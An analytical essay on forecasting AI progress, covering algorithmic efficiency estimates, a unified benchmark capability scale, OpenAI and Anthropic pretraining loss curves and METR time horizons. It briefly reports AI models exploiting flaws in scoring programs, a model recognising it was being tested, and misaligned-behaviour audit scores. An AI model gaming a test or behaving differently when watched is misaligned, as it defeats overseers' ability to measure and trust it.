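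Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Statistical fits like the one in the 2024 study assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is false. Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than the study found. Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make every benchmark-based estimate somewhat too high.

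### What the range does to effective compute

With training compute growing fourfold a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency makes effective compute grow 12-fold a year, and a sixfold gain makes it grow 24-fold. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. Its first and last rows use the ends of Ho's 80% interval.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute | Time to cross 1,000x | Time to cross 10,000x |
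|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8x | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 3x | 12x | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 6x | 24x | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10x | 40x | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 50x | 200x | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Effective compute would reach 10,000 times its December 2026 level in August 2030 if efficiency triples each year, and in October 2029 if it grows sixfold each year. Doubling the yearly gain in efficiency brings the date forward by only ten months because compute keeps growing at the same rate. Across Ho's whole interval, the date ranges from late summer 2028 to May 2031. The usual disagreement over training compute, whether it grows fourfold or fivefold a year, moves the August 2030 date by less than four months.

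Forecasters do not always use the estimates they cite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the sixfold figure for algorithmic progress, but "conservatively" assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Because it takes compute growth as fourfold, this leaves 2.5-fold for algorithms. On this assumption the larger gap takes four years to cross, instead of 2.9 with the sixfold figure.

These differences only appear when the forecaster has fixed the gap independently of the growth rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, did this by starting from the human brain, and an underestimate of algorithmic progress may have made its dates more than a decade too late. Many people instead define the gap as another advance like that of the past three years, which is about 1,700-fold at 12-fold annual growth and about 13,800-fold at 24-fold. Either way, the next advance takes another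 three years if the rates hold, so the uncertainty about efficiency doesn't affect the date. It does affect the date if a forecaster takes the gap from one study and the growth rate from another. For example, crossing the 13,800-fold gap at 12-fold a year would take about three years and ten months.

### Gains that grow with compute

Multiplying the two rates assumes that they are independent. Under that assumption, if compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow threefold or sixfold a year from algorithmic progress alone. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the rates are independent and found good reasons to doubt it.

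They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They changed its components back to older versions one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the Transformer design itself cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even after adding published estimates for things they had not tested, such as better datasets, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

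The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Some loss always remains because text is never fully predictable. The rest was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows with compute. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

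At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gain from switching to early Transformers is 352-fold. Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains depend on compute, make up 88% of the total. (An earlier version of the paper, which MIT FutureTech summarised, gave 91% at a larger scale.) The 2024 estimate is 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total.

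Developers had to switch from LSTMs to Transformers only once, but the efficiency gained from the switch grew with each later increase in compute. When efficiency is measured against LSTMs, that growth counts as continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its growth rate relative to ordinary Transformers is zero because they are always twice as efficient as those.

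In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman worked out what this could mean if compute stayed constant. Based on the figures in the paper's first version, efficiency doubled about every seven months (3.3-fold a year) between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year). Almost all of that slower growth still comes from the switch to Transformers, and growth would be slower still without another change of that size. Tillman adds that two other studies found that the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute, which would make even more of past progress depend on scale.

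The evidence comes from very small models. The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers more than four orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The LSTM line is the weaker of the two, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all of these variations.

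It is less clear whether the finding applies to progress in 2026. The study covers innovations only up to 2023, leaves out post-training and did not test better data experimentally. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms can. But Tillman thinks reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, probably works better at larger scales, although nobody has measured by how much.

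Compute could also affect whether researchers find new algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concluded from a literature review and small tests that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that researchers had first developed all three of the largest ones at tiny scale. Tillman's argument is compatible with both claims, because a researcher can invent a method on a small model even though its advantage is easier to notice on a large one. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until today, its advantage would be hard to miss, since even a bad version might beat an LSTM a hundredfold at current scales.

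Tillman leaves open whether progress at constant compute will be slow. Larger scales may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and the future pool of ideas could be richer than the past one. Past rates would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

### Davidson's reply and the missing data

Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, accepts that many innovations depend on scale but expects the resulting error to be small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that the error depends on how much compute grows between the two models being compared. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it, and by a factor of four once training runs have grown a thousandfold. A company that measures only at the end will credit its researchers with the full fourfold saving,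 although most of it came from the growth in compute.

Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with the algorithms they used for the last one. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of compute, it would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model on 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as in 2025. If the old algorithms need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress.

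More frequent comparisons would reduce the error further. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.4-fold in three months, so a scale-dependent method gains little value between comparisons. Both models in each comparison are also Transformers, so the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs doesn't affect the result.

This is a good defence of companies' internal figures, if companies do measure that way, but a much weaker defence of the public estimates. The 2024 study spans eleven years and includes the switch from LSTMs. Ho and colleagues assume that k never changes because they have too little data to test whether it does. Davidson's correction also holds only the training run's compute constant. The company found its 2026 algorithms using the compute its researchers had for experiments in 2026, and might not have found them with less.

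A difference of about a quarter in the annual rate of algorithmic progress matters for long forecasts. With algorithmic progress alone, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years at 3.3-fold a year and 7.5 years at 2.5-fold.

Companies could largely settle the size of the error by training each year's algorithms at several scales and publishing the results. Training the old algorithms at the new scale would show how much they gain from compute alone, and training the new ones at the old scale would show how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing. Davidson wants companies to publish such data, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues that companies should release data that only they have. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their pretraining loss over time, but a falling loss could come from more compute, better algorithms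 or better data. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much compute each point used and see some runs in which only one of the three had changed.

Outside researchers could repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with far more compute, and vary the training data as well as the network. Ho also suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute, and measuring efficiency in post-training. That measurement may be the hardest of these for outsiders, because companies publish little about how much compute they use in post-training.

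## Benchmark scores on a single scale, and pretraining loss

Compute and algorithmic efficiency are inputs to AI progress. Forecasters can also extrapolate measures of its results, mainly time horizons, benchmark scores and pretraining loss.

A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because its scores can't rise above 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Extending that line, at about 14 points a year, would have predicted a perfect score in 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A line through the last three scores would also mislead, because it would suggest that AI had almost stopped improving.

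Scores are uninformative at the bottom of the range too. GPT-2 got 32.4% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-2 and much better models would all score zero. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two between the bottom and top of their range, which is too short to show a long-run trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main problems with current evaluations.

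### How the single scale works

Ho and colleagues, whose sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress rests on the same work, combined many short-lived benchmarks into one long series. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped (logistic) curve connects them to the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, which sets how quickly the score rises from there, is steep if the questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

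The table applies the formula to three models, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated. The two benchmarks are invented. Both have a slope of 4, and their difficulties are 1.5 and 2.5.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 91% | 16% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

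On the common scale, each model is about half a unit better than the one above it. Progress seems to be slowing down on the easier benchmark, where the gain shrinks from 31 points to 8, and speeding up on the harder one, where it grows from 14 points to 48.

Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but they overlap enough to place the models on a single scale. If one model has a score only on an easier benchmark and another only on a harder one, a third model with scores on both shows how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare the first two. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these overlapped too little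 with the rest.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a model's capability value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. This assumption holds fairly well, but not for every skill. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that specialises in the skills most benchmarks test will therefore look further ahead than it is.

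### The extrapolation to October 2028

Although the fit used no release dates or compute figures, the capabilities of the leading models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years. This adds 1.65 units, twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

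To make 4.4 units easier to interpret, they converted it into a time horizon. For models that METR had also tested, capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), and the fitted relation is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The result for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably calendar weeks of 168 hours rather than working weeks of 40 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. Rounding can explain the difference between 11 and 17, since an extra 0.1 units makes the horizon 1.45 times as long. On this reading, 17 weeks is around 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work, rather than the four months it would be with 40-hour weeks.

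The interval is wide because small errors in the slope add up over three years and the formula then exponentiates the total. The slowest and fastest slopes in the confidence interval differ by 0.22 units a year, or 0.66 units after three years. The formula turns 0.66 units into a factor of 11.4, which is almost exactly the ratio of 30 weeks to 2.6, so uncertainty in the slope accounts for the whole width. The interval doesn't account for errors in the conversion to time horizons or the chance that the trend changes. It also looks low for a central estimate of 17 weeks, because applying the same slopes to that estimate would give about 6 to 64 weeks.

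The same uncertainty, an elevenfold range in the time horizon, amounts to only about fifteen months when expressed as dates. At 0.67 units a year, AI gains the 1.65 units by spring 2028, and at 0.45 it gains them by June 2029.

The forecast agrees closely with the worked example at the start, in which the time horizon doubled every 4.3 months and reached a work-year of 2,000 hours in September 2028. But this agreement does not independently confirm the date, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's time horizons. The conversion also carries over any gap between METR's tasks and real work, a problem Naam raises with horizons inferred from benchmark scores.

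### The ECI and its growth rate

Epoch AI applies the same method in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with newer data and a scale that uses larger numbers. It also publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so a reader can convert an ECI value into an expected score on that benchmark.

Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that Ivanov uses for comparison in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At that rate, a one-point lead equals about three weeks of progress, and the best public model would reach roughly 169 by December.

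Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. It adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 186.3 for an internal model from November. Plotting these scores on Epoch AI's trend line would show a jump caused partly by the change of scale.

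When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit to their data put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. They attribute the faster growth mostly to reasoning models. Extrapolated from October 2025, capability would reach 4.4 units in June 2030 at the earlier rate and in about March 2028 at the later rate. The published forecast of October 2028 uses an average over both periods.

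Such a break is hard to recognise soon after it happens. In simulations with moderate noise, the researchers could detect a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average.

A single company may also cause a break in the overall trend line. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar figure for Anthropic's own index. The frontier as a whole therefore did not speed up twice. If each company gets one such boost when it masters large-scale training of reasoning models,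 Anthropic's current slope will not keep steepening, and the ECI trend since 2024 remains a reasonable guide.

### What if the scale is not linear in log compute?

Extending the line to 2028 assumes that a given multiple of effective compute always adds the same number of units, however capable the models already are. Ho and colleagues' average value for k, the gain from extra compute, is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 units. Growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 26-fold a year. Better algorithms contribute 0.30 of the 0.55 units, and the remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, in line with direct estimates.

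The estimated capabilities fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. This is a weak test because models with more compute were usually also newer and had better algorithms. The three Llama families avoid that problem, but they include no model near today's frontier.

If extra compute adds less capability at higher levels, progress on the scale will slow even if compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rates. If k fell to 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1, effective compute growing 26-fold a year would add only 0.39 units a year, and the 4.4-unit gain would be reached in December 2029, fourteen months later than projected. With Llama 2's k of 0.20, it would be reached in April 2028.

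The scale is also least reliable at the top. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are. The spacing at the top may change as better models take the tests.

### Why pretraining loss extrapolates smoothly

Pretraining loss has no maximum score. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how it is calculated using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to the fourth. They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. OpenAI calls this average "log-perplexity".

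The case for extrapolating it goes back to 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss followed a simple power law in compute:

loss = (constant / compute)^exponent

Similar laws held for the number of parameters and the amount of training text. *Pretraining Scaling in Large Language Models* recounts that the curves stayed smooth across several orders of magnitude. Averaging the loss over many tokens helps keep them smooth, because each small improvement in prediction lowers the loss slightly, whereas a test question adds to the score only when the model answers it correctly.

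AI companies still rely on such curves. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI company Magic, fits one to the company's current training recipe and projects it beyond its largest run. The losses at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP were 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The last tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about half as much as each of the previous two. Loss has a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is.

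Pretraining loss falls smoothly with compute when researchers keep the training recipe the same. Forecasting a date requires plotting loss against time, and that curve also depends on when companies choose to train larger models and how good their methods are by then.

### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732.

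Most of this improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows when the loss would reach that range at three rates of decline, starting from 0.732 on 22 November 2026.

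| Yearly fall in loss | Based on | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | Since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.049 | Average from GPT-4 to the unreleased model | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.022 | 2022 to early 2026 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

The choice of period moves the later date by two years. There are good reasons to doubt that the fastest rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more compute available than its previous runs had used. If so, the fastest rate would reflect a one-time catch-up, and the middle row would be a better guide than the top one. gw offers this as the simplest explanation to rule out, not as an established fact.

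The early part of the curve may also be too flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results for open models reduce this concern, since they hardly changed when loss was measured on web text instead of code.

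Anthropic answered with its own curve on 4 December. Its losses come from different data in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. It fell more than twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, between Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and the best internal model of November (0.225). Counting only released models makes the acceleration look smaller, since the strongest of them, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account of a company catching up.

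Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match OpenAI's fall in loss. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested, as a preliminary hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted from such improvements to lowering loss. For now, extrapolating OpenAI's loss suggests dramatic progress in 2027, while extrapolating the ECI suggests another gain of roughly 17 points that year.

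### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, and not cross them until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a better guide to capability than total training compute. But Kaplan sees three problems with using it as a limit, one of which is just as serious for forecasters.

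Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that a model's loss tends to put a lower limit on its capability but no upper one.

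Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) was not reflected in lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, capability would keep rising at about half the current rate even if pretraining stopped improving.

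It is hard to name a pretraining loss at which any milestone arrives. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through further post-training alone, in which case the milestone would need no further fall in loss.

The second problem is that companies could easily raise their models' loss without weakening the finished models, by changing the final stage of pretraining or adding other training objectives. Customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An agreed limit would give companies a reason to do subtler versions of this, and the published curves would then be much less useful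 for forecasting.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of its recent models, misaligned behaviour fell steadily with model size, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan regards this evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A shift to heavier reinforcement learning would also matter for forecasts, because more of the progress would come from training that pretraining loss does not measure.

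## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is measured on finished models and expressed in hours of skilled human work. It therefore reflects what models learn by attempting tasks, which pretraining loss leaves out, and it has a natural unit, which a capability index lacks. But the hours depend on a series of measurements and choices, some of which affect the time horizon's estimated growth rate as well as its level.

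### From test runs to a doubling time

METR starts with a set of 228 tasks (version 1.1, January 2026), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

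METR then connects the AI to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. After adjusting this setup on a small separate set of tasks, METR runs the AI six independent times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success, p, for any task length:

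log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(task length)

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how steeply its chances fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. For 80% it must equal 1.39, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/b doublings lower. In the original paper, METR found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

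| Task length | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

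Finally, METR takes the models that had the longest horizons when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. As Fithian points out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so the method does not build in exponential growth. However, the line in version 1.1 is fitted to only 11 models.

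All of this works only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. It is a good guide across METR's whole set of tasks, apart from the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. But on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved, and a model's chance of completing it. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, still doesn't know why.

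The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to running time. A long list of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide up the problems.

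### The successive estimates

The table lists METR's doubling times by task set and by the release dates of the models included.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | – |
| Version 1.0 (170 tasks) | since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162 to 223 days |
| Version 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129 to 211 days |
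| Version 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | – |
| Version 1.1 (228 tasks) | since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | – |
| Version 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| Version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| Old and new tasks, November 2026 | up to autumn 2026 | 3.6 months | – |

The two versions agree on the long-run figure, but this is weak confirmation because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks. The versions also share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating them as independent replications.

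The November doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is the same as the version 1.0 figure for models since 2024, and longer than the version 1.1 figure for those years. It looks like another acceleration when compared with seven months or 4.3 months, but the simplest reading is that the fast growth that began around 2024 continued through 2026 without getting faster.

METR's page of time horizons shows how much of this growth the older tasks could measure. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The most recent addition was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, the same day METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours. The November update uses longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a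 work week.

If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every 4.2 months. Measured from Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before Opus 4.6, it doubled once every 3.3 months. Both figures are rough because they rely on a rounded number and different sets of tasks, but METR's figure of 3.6 months lies between them.

### What changes the rate

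METR's version 1.1 gives doubling times of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending only on whether the fit starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. In the original paper, the growth rates from 2019 and 2023 were within 11% of each other once METR left out the very short tasks. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. Later models and the version 1.1 tasks confirmed the faster rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, which suggests a gradual acceleration. METR's 89-day figure, calculated five months later with newer models and more tasks, suggests a much sharper one.

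**Task mix.** For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new set changed some models' horizons a lot:

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
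| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in version 1.0 and 6.5 times in version 1.1. About four fifths of the difference comes from version 1.1's lower estimate for GPT-4. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from revising the estimate of what AI could do in 2023, and is not evidence about recent models. GPT-4's horizon also falls in the range of task lengths where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length. In that range, a small change in the success rate produces a large change in the estimated horizon, which may be why GPT-4's estimate fell so much.

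METR switched to different testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the switch alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. That shortens the doubling time between those two models from 3.7 months to about 3.4. METR considers the software a small part of the overall change, and on the new tasks the old and new software gave nearly the same results.

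Even after revisions, the tasks are also biased toward the kind that companies can train models on. METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, and it needs tasks that a program can score. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

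**Success rate.** METR's 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar long-run trends, but the gap between them has varied. tdo (2025), in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, compared METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The 50% horizon rose by about half, from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by a quarter, from 20 minutes to 25. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was about ten, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Forecasters who used the 80% horizon would therefore have seen slower progress in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 than those who used the 50% horizon.

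This widening may be an artefact of the logistic curve, which has only two parameters and so can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. Fithian tested an alternative that METR had already tried, in which every AI has the same slope b. It predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method on all but one of twelve measures. With a common slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons have the same doubling time. The current data aren't enough to tell whether reliability is really falling behind. METR won't estimate a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

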